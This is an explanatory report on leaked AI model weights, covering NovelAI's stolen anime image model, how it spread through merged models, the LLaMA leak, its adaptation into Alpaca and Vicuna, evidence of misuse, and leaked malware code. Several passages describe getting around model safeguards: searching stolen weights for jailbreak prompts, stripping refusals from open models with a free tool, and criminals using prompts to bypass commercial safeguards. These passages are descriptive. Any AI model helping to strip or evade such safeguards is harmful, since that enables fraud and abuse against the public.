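Leaked source code is rarely as complete as model weights are. Shawn Presser was running LLaMA about half an hour after finding Meta's link, while the people porting Grand Theft Auto V were still getting an error screen after three months. Presser needed suitable hardware and Meta's public software, but he did not have to understand what any of the billions of numbers in the weights did, and even Meta's engineers could not have explained most of them.

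Changing a model doesn't require the original team either. To alter a game, a programmer has to find the right lines of code and work out what else depends on them. Fine-tuning a model mainly requires examples of the desired behaviour. It takes some skill, but the same skills and methods work on many models.

A programmer can read source code to see how a feature was built, but can learn little from model weights about the data and methods that produced them. A competitor with stolen weights would therefore have a finished product without knowing how to make the next one. The competitor's advantage would shrink each time the owner or anyone else released a better model.

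Someone with a copy of a model can search it for flaws, much as they could with leaked source code. They can test it privately as often as they like and calculate how changes to a prompt affect the answer. This makes it easier to find prompts that get around the model's safeguards, and some of those prompts may work on the version the owner still offers to customers.

A company using stolen weights would also be harder to catch than one using stolen game code. It could keep the model on its own servers and send customers only the answers, so the owner would have no file to compare with the original.

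## How NovelAI's stolen model lived on in models derived from it

In October 2022, five months before the LLaMA leak, an intruder stole an image model from NovelAI, a subscription service run by the US company Anlatan. Hobbyists soon mixed the stolen weights into new models with other names. Some models likely descended from the stolen one were still online in 2026.

### The break-in

NovelAI started in 2021 as a tool for writing stories. On 3 October 2022 it added image generation, using a version of Stable Diffusion that it had fine-tuned on anime pictures. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that draws a picture from a text description. Subscribers paid $10 to $25 a month, and the cheapest plan covered about 200 images.

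NovelAI said that three days later, on 6 October, someone got into its GitHub account and other code stores, and that the leak contained proprietary software and source code. Exactly how the intruder got in remains unclear. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) dates the public release of the model and its training code to the same day. People shared them by torrent.

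To run the model, hobbyists needed little more than its main file, which was about 4 gigabytes, and an existing free program for running Stable Diffusion. Most people called the program AUTOMATIC1111, after its developer's username. *NovelAI Tutorial* (2022), a log kept by anonymous hobbyists, reports that by 9 October they could reproduce the output of NovelAI's full model in that program. They had only partly succeeded with the "curated" model, which NovelAI had trained on a smaller and cleaner set of images.

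novelai.dev's *新闻*, a news page in a Chinese community guide, records that on 10 October a tester found the program would run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. A day later, the program had a new setting that made its pictures more like those from NovelAI's own service.

The leak mattered most in places where NovelAI had no customers. Zhang and colleagues explain that China had no domestic provider of this kind, and that government policy, language and payment systems kept people there from using foreign ones. The leaked model and tutorials for it spread quickly on Chinese social media, among people who could not have bought a $10 NovelAI subscription instead.

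### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111

NovelAI used hypernetworks, small additional networks that adjust a model's style. Soon after the leak, the developer AUTOMATIC added hypernetwork support to the free program so that it could make fuller use of the leaked files.

The guide at novelai.dev gives a second-hand account of both sides of the argument that followed. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, reportedly accused AUTOMATIC of stealing code. AUTOMATIC replied that the code came from older, open research, that the disputed function had been public since December 2021, and that NovelAI had used AUTOMATIC's work. An administrator of the Stable Diffusion community then asked AUTOMATIC to remove the feature because NovelAI's main developers were convinced it came from the leaked code. AUTOMATIC refused, and the community banned AUTOMATIC from its Discord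 server. By 13 October, the pinned guide on Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum no longer listed AUTOMATIC's program.

None of this slowed the use of the model. AUTOMATIC kept updating the program, and by 11 October people could use it to train their own hypernetworks. Even if AUTOMATIC had given in, anyone could have kept an older version or written the feature again.

Days after the leak, NovelAI published some of its methods itself in a blog post about how it had changed Stable Diffusion. One change involved CLIP, the component that turns the user's text into numbers. NovelAI took those numbers from CLIP's second-to-last layer, because the values change abruptly in the last one.

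### How merging works

To merge two models, a program takes a weighted average of the numbers in the same position in each:

*merged* = (1 − *a*) × *A* + *a* × *B*,

where *a* is the share given to model *B*. Suppose that each model has only two weights, and that *A* is (0.2, −0.6) and *B* is (0.4, 0.2). An equal mix is (0.3, −0.2). If *B* gets only a quarter, the result is (0.25, −0.4). A real image model of this kind has about a billion weights, but the arithmetic is the same. A home computer can do it in minutes, without any training data.

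Averaging two models that different teams trained from scratch would normally produce nonsense, because each stores its abilities in different places. It works for these models because they share an ancestor. Call Stable Diffusion's weights *S*, the changes that NovelAI made to them *N*, and the changes that some other hobbyist made *H*. The merged model is then

(1 − *a*)(*S* + *N*) + *a*(*S* + *H*) = *S* + (1 − *a*)*N* + *aH*.

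A mix of NovelAI's model and another model keeps all of Stable Diffusion, along with the effects of NovelAI's training at reduced strength. An equal mix can therefore draw anime characters much as NovelAI's model did, with some of the other model's style.

Repeated merging dilutes the original. After three equal merges with unrelated models, one eighth of NovelAI's changes would remain. But hobbyists also use a method called "add difference", which can strengthen one ingredient again:

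*result* = *A* + *m*(*B* − *C*).

If *B* and *C* are two versions of one model, subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between them, and *m* sets how much of that difference to add.

A merged file also has a new fingerprint, so a website that blocks the leaked file by its fingerprint will let every merge through.

Developers may be able to make merging harder. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) tests a method called MergeGUARD on image and language models. The method alters a model's weights so that the model should still work by itself but merge badly. The developer would have to do this before the leak, and a thief could still run the protected model as it is.

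### From the leaked file to Anything V3 and beyond

The best-known suspected descendant is Anything V3, an anime model that appeared on Hugging Face within weeks of the leak. Hobbyists widely assumed that it contained NovelAI's weights. One described a later model as built on Anything V3, with most of the NovelAI material removed. This shows what hobbyists believed, but they may have been repeating each other.

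The evidence that Anything V3 descends from the leak is moderate. Its timing and style fit, and people who built on it treated the link as common knowledge, but no recipe from its creator is widely known. Linaqruf, who ran a popular page for the model, did not claim to know where it came from. In a notice that survives in a copy called *Anything Preservation*, Linaqruf called it a "mysterious non-sense model" and admitted feeling guilty whenever it appeared on Hugging Face's trending list.

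According to the same notice, a user called andite made Anything V4.0 by merging their own fine-tuned model with "many mysterious model", and Linaqruf suggested the name because the quality was similar. Despite its name, V4.0 may therefore contain Anything V3, NovelAI's weights, both or neither. An anonymous complaint on Hugging Face's *anything-v4.0* page alleges that it contains the leaked file, but the complaint's title gives no proof, and the account's name, crackedNovelailLEAKmodel, suggests that someone created it to make such accusations.

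The evidence is much better for Treebark, a model from a Korean forum. Its recipe, which *aichan pick* reproduces, starts with Anything V3 and adds 20% of the difference between two files called "animefull" and "animesfw". Animefull is the name of NovelAI's full model in the leak. If the recipe is accurate, whoever made Treebark used the stolen files directly, even if Anything V3 has no connection to NovelAI.

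Another anonymous account, githubLEAKnovelai, complained that the recipes for OrangeMixs, a popular family of merged models, included the leaked file. The complaint alone is weak evidence. If it is true, at least one later model derives from the leaked file too, because *aichan pick* also lists LamentMix, which someone built on AOM3, a member of the OrangeMixs family.

Many creators could not have said reliably whether their models contained the leaked NovelAI model. In the discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked because they wanted to avoid the leak. The creator replied that the base did not contain it but that one of the models merged in might have, and that they had forgotten which models those were. Another creator's list of component models had question marks in two places. The leaked weights could therefore end up in the work of people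 who were trying to avoid them.

A better test would compare the weights themselves. An investigator could subtract Stable Diffusion's weights from both NovelAI's model and the suspected model, then check whether the remaining changes point in the same direction. Models trained separately should match only weakly, while a merge containing a large share of NovelAI's model should match strongly. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a large-scale map of how public models descend from one another. Such a map could show that two models are related, but it would not always show which came first or whether their makers had permission.

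Download counts are too incomplete to show how many people used these models. Hugging Face reported 2,315 downloads in a month for the *Anything Preservation* copy, one of several, and it does not track downloads for some of the merges. But the models lasted. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) included Anything V4.0 and V4.5, and the page *anything-v3.0* was still up in July 2026.

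### NovelAI's takedown notices

NovelAI's known notices targeted people distributing the leaked files. On 12 November 2022, 37 days after the leak, Anlatan sent Google two complaints about notebooks that gave users the leaked model. The notebooks were on Colab, a Google service that lets people run programs on Google's computers through a browser. A user copied the text of both complaints into a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, as evidence against Anything V3. Neither complaint mentions that model, and another user replied that Anlatan had not sent a notice about it.

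Anlatan sent GitHub a notice on 30 November about a project that linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of "hydra", part of the software behind NovelAI's service. The notice, which GitHub (2022) published, lists 23 forks. Sixteen had "NovelAI" in their names, while the main project and the other seven forks used "ImageAI", so the owner had probably renamed the project to make it less conspicuous. Anlatan complained that this was the second time it had caught this user distributing its material. GitHub gave at least some of the owners a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

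On 19 October, before any of these notices, the novelai.dev guide noted that download links for various models were failing and asked readers to share spare ones. But the leaked model later appeared on Hugging Face under its own name. Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror* openly states that hackers stole the files, and that many of the ready-made packages for generating images at home consist of AUTOMATIC1111's program and this model.

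Merged models would have been harder to target because their origins were often unclear. Even if a host removes derived models, they may stay available elsewhere. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, and its users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face.

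### What the leak did to artists' prices

Very few leaks have measurable effects, but this one may have changed what Chinese customers offered to pay for drawings. Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a site where people commission artists. They compared *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with wallpapers, which NovelAI's model was less suited to making. They subtracted the change in the wallpaper market after the leak from the change in the *tachie* market. The difference is the effect of the leak if the two markets would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

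They report that prices fell 64%, orders rose 121% and revenue rose 56%. Those figures cannot all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36% of the old price would have cut revenue by about 20%. The mistake seems to be in the conversion. The statistical model measured changes in logarithms, and the researchers read the results directly as percentages. The correct conversions are

- price: *e*^−0.643 − 1 = −47%
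- orders: *e*^1.21 − 1 = +235%
- revenue: *e*^0.567 − 1 = +76%

These do fit together. Prices roughly halved, and customers posted more than three times as many orders.

This is less clearly good news for artists than the study suggests. The study bases its view on the 97% of later orders that went to artists who had joined the site before the leak. But with the same conversion, artists completed about 3.2 times as many *tachie* orders for about twice the money. They were better off only if each drawing took them much less time, perhaps because they used the model themselves.

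The link to the leak is also less certain than the study suggests. The study compares only two markets, so anything else that affected character drawings that autumn would look like an effect of the leak, and the very small margins of error mean little. The "price" is the lower end of the budget a customer posted, which may differ from what the customer paid. The data also cover more than four months after the leak, and by the end of that period people could use other free anime models. The figures are best read as a rough estimate of what happened when free anime generators, of which NovelAI's was the first to spread widely, reached China.

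### What happened to NovelAI

NovelAI stayed in business by replacing the stolen model. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, a guide written by a user, dates the third version to 15 November 2023. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company based it on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. For the fourth version, NovelAI trained its own model from scratch. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, training the fifth took 268,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's B200s, about a quarter as many as Meta used for the largest LLaMA, but on much faster chips.

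NovelAI eventually published the official version of the leaked model, which it calls its "oldest anime model", and offers the weights for research and personal use. The weights were public by 11 September 2024, when a user proposed a correction to the model's page (TheFresh, 2024, *Update README.md*). NovelAI has since also retired its second version and a model for drawing animal characters, and released the weights of both.

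Publishing the old weights did not settle the licensing status of the merges, because NovelAI's licence forbids commercial use while Anything V3's allows it. The decision to publish suggests that the first model was no longer worth much to Anlatan within two years. The company's revenue is private, so outsiders can't tell how many subscriptions it lost because of the leak, or whether the publicity brought in new ones.

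### Other leaks of model weights

Most of the other known leaks involved models that their developers were about to publish anyway.

| Model | When it leaked | How | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Probably through a researcher with early access | Released it that month |
| Miqu (Mistral) | January 2024 | A customer's employee | Asked for credit |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 22 July 2024 | Unknown | Released it the next day |
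| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Early August 2025 | Files briefly visible on Hugging Face | Released it within days |

Stable Diffusion is the only one of the four with documented harm from the leaked copy. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* reports that 4chan users generated pornographic images of celebrities with it. The leak let them start earlier, but the official release would have given them the same ability later that month.

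Mistral had no plan to publish Miqu. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old model, which Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, which may have helped it identify the customer. Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal from Hugging Face. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already had better models. Hobbyists soon merged Miqu with other Llama 2 models, as they had done with NovelAI's, producing models such as Midnight Miqu.

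The Llama model leaked on 4chan was far larger. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion parameters, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than three times the size of all four original LLaMA models combined. Few hobbyists had the hardware to run it, and anyone who needed more than a day to download the torrent could have had the official version just as soon.

One person who had saved OpenAI's files could not run them at first, presumably because no public software yet supported the model's design. OpenAI's official release included that software. Someone who stole the weights of a secret model with an unusual design might face the same problem for longer, unless the code was stolen too, as it was at NovelAI.

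Later break-ins at AI companies have not produced another public case like NovelAI's. In November 2025, a hacker took source code and customer data from Suno, which makes an AI music generator, but no leak of Suno's weights is publicly known. Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno's data breach* reports that the break-in became public about eight months later. In the same length of time after the NovelAI leak, hobbyists had made several generations of merged models.

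## Who used LLaMA, and what harm followed

Few of the people who downloaded LLaMA in early March 2023 had a computer that could run its largest version. Within about ten weeks, a hobbyist was running that version without a graphics chip, and university teams had turned the smaller versions into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. It is much harder to find out what harm anyone did with LLaMA.

### The falling cost of running LLaMA

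A model's weights take up roughly this much memory:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At the usual 16 bits per weight, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up about 130 gigabytes. In the interview posted under the name shawwn, Shawn Presser explained that running such a model usually took eight A100s, the data-centre chips Meta had used to train LLaMA, and that few hobbyists could get a server with eight. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte A100, so the user renting a chip for $1.50 an hour was able to run it by 5 March, about two days after the leak. Eight chips would have cost $12 an hour. In a comment that shawwn reproduced, the user reported that the model could translate, tell jokes and write working code.

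Most people still couldn't run LLaMA at home. On 8 March The Verge quoted Stella Biderman, director of the AI research group EleutherAI, calling computing power the "number one constraint" on using the model effectively.

Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each parameter in 4 bits, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model to about 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8. The programmer Simon Willison had the smaller model working that night and the larger one the next morning (Willison 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). He had expected to wait a few more years to run a model of that class on a personal computer.

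Other people soon tried smaller machines. Willison collected reports of the 7-billion-parameter model running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and on a phone. In May, 3.14.by's *65B LLaMA on CPU* described running the largest model on ordinary processors. The speeds were in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An answer of 300 words has about 400 tokens, so it would have taken this long:

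| Date in 2023 | Parameters | Computer | Time for 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 7 billion | Raspberry Pi 4 | About 67 minutes |
| 13 March | 7 billion | Pixel 6 phone | About 3 hours |
| May | 65 billion | 64 processor cores, 64 GB of memory | About 3 minutes |

Running LLaMA on the phone was little more than a stunt. But a patient person could do real work on the machine in the last row, and nobody else would see the prompts.

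### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was awkward to talk to because it had learned to continue text. A user who wanted an explanation of relativity had to begin the explanation and let the model finish it. OpenAI had dealt with this in its own models through instruction tuning, fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. Willison (2023) called LLaMA's lack of instruction tuning "an enormous usability problem" in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

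A Stanford team (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*) showed on 13 March how cheaply others could fix the problem. They started with 175 requests and responses that people had written, and used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on those examples in three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. Training that LLaMA model had taken about 82,000 chip-hours, or $123,000 at $1.50 an hour, which is more than a thousand times the cost of the fine-tuning.

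Five of the students compared Alpaca's answers with those of the OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had helped build Alpaca. Alpaca often made things up, and it named the wrong city as Tanzania's capital. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that much of Alpaca's performance probably came from LLaMA. The fine-tuning mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had.

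Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group from five universities, made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost at around $300. The team asked GPT-4 to score several chatbots on 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, and the total for LLaMA without fine-tuning was about three quarters of Vicuna's. LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and found GPT-4 a poor judge of mathematics and code.

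The two projects showed that a small team with a good base model could train a usable chatbot in a day or less. But both relied on a base model that others had made and on text from OpenAI's models.

### Which users needed the leak

Stanford's Alpaca and LMSYS's Vicuna would probably have existed without the leak, so counting them among its effects would exaggerate what it did. Neither team explained how it got LLaMA, but both worked at the kind of institution whose applications Meta was approving, and both tried to follow Meta's licence. At Stanford, Taori and colleagues published their data and method, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights.

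The leak let more people use the work Stanford and LMSYS had done with LLaMA. Anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the Stanford training for less than $100. According to LMSYS's *FastChat*, LMSYS published "delta weights", the differences between the weights of its Vicuna model and LLaMA's. If a number in LLaMA is 0.20 and the same number in Vicuna is 0.23, the delta file contains 0.03, and a user adds the two files together to get Vicuna. LMSYS did this to respect Meta's licence, since the delta is useless without LLaMA. But because LLaMA was on a public torrent, almost anyone could reconstruct Vicuna.

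Hobbyists depended on the leak much more directly. Gerganov's program came without weights, and users officially had to apply to Meta for them. Willison recalled in a 2023 conference talk, summarised by AI Engineer, that in practice people got them from the torrent link someone had proposed adding to Meta's project page. On 18 March, Replicate (2023), a company that runs AI models for customers, wrote that people had already built a "ridiculous amount of stuff" around LLaMA, although Meta had not released the weights widely.

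Some misuse may have come from approved downloads rather than the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter model into a chatbot on Discord, and people prompted it to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said the model was a legitimate download. If so, Meta's approval process had allowed the kind of misuse that critics expected from the leak.

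### Why Meta released Llama 2 openly

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2, making its weights far more widely available than LLaMA's and letting most companies use them commercially.

The timing suggests that the leak influenced the decision. Once LLaMA was public, Meta could no longer learn much about the risks by restricting it, and hobbyists had shown how much unpaid development an open model would attract. But the licence kept businesses away. Willison predicted on 11 March that LLaMA would probably remain a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its terms, and Meta may have reached the same conclusion.

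But Meta had favoured openness before the leak. In 2022 it had published most sizes of an earlier language model, OPT, and offered the largest to researchers on request. It also had a commercial reason to continue, because its rivals sold access to their models while Meta made its money from advertising. It risked losing developers to other open-weight models, which were appearing by the time it released Llama 2.

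Meta's statements during those months fit either explanation. Fortune (2023) reported within days of the leak that Meta would continue its open research. A spokesperson defended approving users one by one, telling CyberScoop that the existing strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Two weeks later Meta was still sending takedown notices. In June Mark Zuckerberg reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science at a staff meeting, according to VentureBeat.

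The leak probably made an open release easier to justify inside Meta, or brought it forward, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. Many more people used Llama 2 and its successors than used the leaked files. If the leak did cause Meta's move to open releases, that was its largest effect, and it is responsible for some of the later models' benefits and harms.

### The first reports of misuse

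Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people after the leak to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Presser expected no wide-scale harm. Three months later, two US senators tried to list what had happened.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Zuckerberg of fraud, malware, harassment and obscene material involving children in a letter of 6 June 2023 (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They had good reason to include the worst examples they could find, but they named only two uses of LLaMA. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and messages, and Stanford had closed the public demonstration of its Alpaca chatbot after it gave wrong and troubling answers. Stanford attributed the closure to hosting costs and inadequate content filters. As examples of serious abuse, the senators cited Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT,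 whose weights OpenAI had never released.

ChatGPT refused a request to write a letter posing as someone's son and asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA could therefore be used for a common fraud, but this doesn't establish that a fraudster used it.

The best account of malicious use in those months is Siegel's *'RedPilled AI'* (2023), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Siegel found 4chan users sharing chatbots that repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, played insulting caricatures of minorities or produced violent sexual stories. Some of the chatbots appeared within two weeks of the leak. The users also exchanged guides so that less skilled people could do the same.

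Siegel's evidence is mostly screenshots, which can't prove what model wrote the text, and some of the users were using Character.AI, a commercial chatbot service, rather than LLaMA. Siegel also says users got past LLaMA's built-in safety features, but the original LLaMA had hardly any. LLaMA made better chatbots of this kind possible, but people could already make them. In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, a free model from EleutherAI, on millions of 4chan posts and let it post on the site without revealing that it was a program. Siegel argues that such chatbots could draw people further into extremism, but gives no case in which one did.

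Criminals also began to sell chatbots that summer. The best known, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J, not LLaMA. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks reported that two later services had the same name, one using xAI's Grok and the other Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Sellers have reason to exaggerate or hide what they are selling, so the models behind many other services are unknown. But the known cases suggest that criminals used whatever model was convenient, including commercial models whose safeguards they could get around with prompts.

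### ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot

The most serious known use of LLaMA may have come from researchers with links to the Chinese military. In 2024 six authors, two of them at the Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for questions about military intelligence. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought it to wide attention that November.

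Accounts disagree about which model the researchers used. The abstract of the original paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, gives the base model as "LLaMA-13B". Pomfret and Pang wrote that it was "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out in July. A version of their story in Pakistan Today has only "Llama 13B". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2, but links to the February 2023 paper and gives a training set of one trillion tokens, which matches the first LLaMA and is half the size of Llama 2's.

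ChatBIT was most likely built on the first generation of LLaMA, which Meta gave only to approved applicants. The researchers could have used the leaked files, or one of the universities involved could have had an application approved. No public account establishes which. ChatBIT may be the clearest case of a military organisation using a leaked model, though the coverage mostly treated it as misuse of a model that Meta had published.

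Even if the weights came from the leak, the leak may have made little difference, because by the time the paper appeared anyone could download Llama 2 in the same size. Its licence prohibited military use but could not stop military users from downloading it. Cheung describes two other Chinese military projects that used Llama 2. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC reported that in a simulation the model improved the scores of a radar-jamming strategy by about 25% to 31%, and researchers linked to the arms maker NORINCO studied it for simulated combat.

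ChatBIT's abilities are also easy to overestimate. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau of Meta called "a drop in the ocean". They reported that it beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on similar dialogues would score well partly by picking up their wording. Pomfret and Pang add that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. That figure seems to come from an informal test of Vicuna, in which GPT-4 judged it against the weaker ChatGPT. Nobody outside the project knows whether the military put ChatBIT into service. Fortune (2024) noted that the LLaMA version involved was by then far from cutting-edge.

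### Why so little harm can be traced to the leak

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they do with it. OpenAI can search its logs to find users who write scam letters, then close their accounts. Meta had no such logs for LLaMA, and a scam letter doesn't show whether LLaMA was used to write it.

A rough calculation shows how much harm could stay hidden. Suppose criminals used LLaMA for *n* scams, and investigators had a probability *q* of tracing each one to the model. The chance that they traced none of them is

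(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is one in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand scams would leave no known case, and about a 0.005% chance that ten thousand would leave none. The lack of known cases would then be weak evidence against a thousand scams and strong evidence against ten thousand. But nobody knows *q*, and if it were one in a million, ten thousand scams would almost certainly go untraced.

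Tracing a scam to LLaMA would still leave the question of what the scammer would have done without it. Suppose people cause *h* harmful incidents a month with a leaked model, a share *s* of which they could have caused with something else, and an equally good free model appears after *m* months. The extra harm from the leak is then

*h*(1 − *s*)*m*.

For LLaMA, *m* was short. Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, was available by early June 2023, and Llama 2 followed in July. If there were 100 incidents a month and 90% of them were possible by other means, the leak would have added 45 incidents over four and a half months. This assumes that the leak did not cause the later releases.

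Experts disagreed about how far ahead LLaMA was when it leaked. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that it was not dramatically bigger than free models such as EleutherAI's, which had 20 billion parameters. Given the release of Falcon, he thought releasing LLaMA had made little difference to how fast such models spread. Presser, who had helped start EleutherAI, considered LLaMA a huge leap over its models. Presser's view fits the first weeks better, because hobbyists did things with LLaMA that they had not managed with the older models, but by that summer Manning's argument was stronger.

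### How the forecasts turned out

Ladish gave no number or date, so the forecast is hard to judge. Nobody has publicly traced a large phishing campaign to LLaMA. Evidence of AI scams more generally did grow, according to Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who told Tech Brew (2024) that there was more evidence of voice cloning and other scams than a few months earlier. He added that it was still unclear how well existing defences would cope. Ladish may therefore have predicted the technology's direction correctly but overestimated how much this leak would matter.

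Writing the messages was probably never the main obstacle. At two tokens a second, the home computer running the largest LLaMA in May 2023 could have written about 640 emails of 200 words a day. A scammer would still have had to find personal details about each target, get past spam filters and collect the money. Vipul Ved Prakash, who helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper ways to produce their messages. His point applies better to bulk spam than to the personalised kind Ladish had in mind.

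On the known evidence, Presser's forecast of no wide-scale harm has held up for LLaMA itself, but Presser underestimated how quickly the model would be adapted. In an interview on 6 March, Presser predicted that researchers might take up to two years to work out how to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT at home. Alpaca appeared a week later and Vicuna after 24 days. Presser had expected the step to require reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training, but fine-tuning on example conversations achieved most of the same result.

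Biderman worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and researchers and make it harder to release models. Within five months, however, Meta released its next LLaMA model more openly than the first.

### Misuse of open-weight models since then

Evidence from 2026 covers far more capable models, and developers published nearly all of them on purpose. Removing such a model's safeguards used to take expertise. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that a free tool could do it in a few minutes on a cheap laptop. At the time, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one such method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

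NPR's examples of what people did with altered models are anecdotes. Several people said they had used them to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended the removal tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. NPR points out that people have also used popular commercial chatbots to plan mass violence, so misuse doesn't always require access to weights. The 6,000 altered models can't be used to count dangerous users, because one person can upload many versions and security researchers use such models too.

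The same tools would work on leaked weights. But these examples are weak evidence of how much extra harm a leak would do, because the people in them could already download a capable model legally.

Some protection might survive a leak if the developer builds it in before training. Early research suggests that leaving material on biological weapons out of the training data makes a model less likely to give dangerous answers about them. Anyone who obtained the weights would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing the model's refusals.

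## How criminals used leaked malware code and exploits

Malware (software written to do harm) is much easier to trace than LLaMA's output because it usually leaves a copy of itself on the victim's machine, which investigators can compare with leaked code. Leaks of criminals' and spies' own tools therefore give the clearest record of how people use a dangerous file after it leaks. In the cases below, attackers used the leaked file itself to do harm, whereas in the cases of Nvidia's stolen certificates and the fake copies of Claude Code, criminals used a leak to deliver malware they had from elsewhere.

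### How investigators trace code

Programmers leave accidental marks in their work, such as a misspelled message or an odd name for a routine step. Two programs that share several of these marks probably have a common origin.

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, used one of the ungrammatical messages in Babuk's code to find related programs. Babuk was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and its source code leaked in 2021. According to *Hypervisor Ransomware* (2023), the researchers compiled the leaked code to get a reference copy. They then searched for other programs containing the message "Doesn't encrypted files" and compared each match with the reference copy.

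Some malware also leaves identifiable patterns in network traffic. Mirai, which hijacks internet-connected devices, put a specific number in every connection attempt where other programs put a random one. A random number would match by chance once in 2³² attempts. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues recorded 370 billion packets of traffic and found 116 billion matches, compared with the roughly 86 they expected by chance.

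Analysts can wrongly trace malware to leaked code when the two share only a freely available component. In February 2023, reports attributed ESXiArgs, ransomware that briefly but severely disrupted some cloud services, to Babuk's leaked code. SentinelLABS compared the two and found little in common except an encryption routine that anyone could have used.

Dates can also cast doubt on whether similar code came from a leak. A sample called RHKRC resembles Babuk and has some features of Revix, a program from the REvil gang. But Revix was already in use in June 2021, three months before Babuk's code leaked. SentinelLABS suggests that the gangs may have hired the same developer, shared code or obtained it through a smaller, earlier leak. It could not confirm that RHKRC came from REvil.

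Even a correct match identifies the tool, not the person using it. In *How many Mirai variants are there?*, Liu and Wang (2018) sorted 21,108 Mirai samples into 116 branches, using a word that each programmer had chosen to put in the code. But one person can choose several words. In July 2018, a single Twitter user published the source code of seven variants. Avast reported in *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet* that they differed little from the original.

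Investigators can look for shared servers as well as shared code. In 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, linked a new program called TuxBot to an existing family of Mirai relatives through an internet address in its source code. Such evidence may become more important as criminals use AI to rewrite programs, because the rewrites that Moumoula and colleagues tested often did not resemble the originals.

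### Zeus

Zeus was a kit for robbing bank accounts. From 2007 criminals bought it and used it to infect people's computers and steal what the victims typed into their banks' websites. In March 2011 the Danish security firm CSIS reported that someone was selling the source code on at least two underground forums. In early May the code appeared on several forums for free. CSIS compiled it and found that it "works like a charm", according to a statement in The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011).

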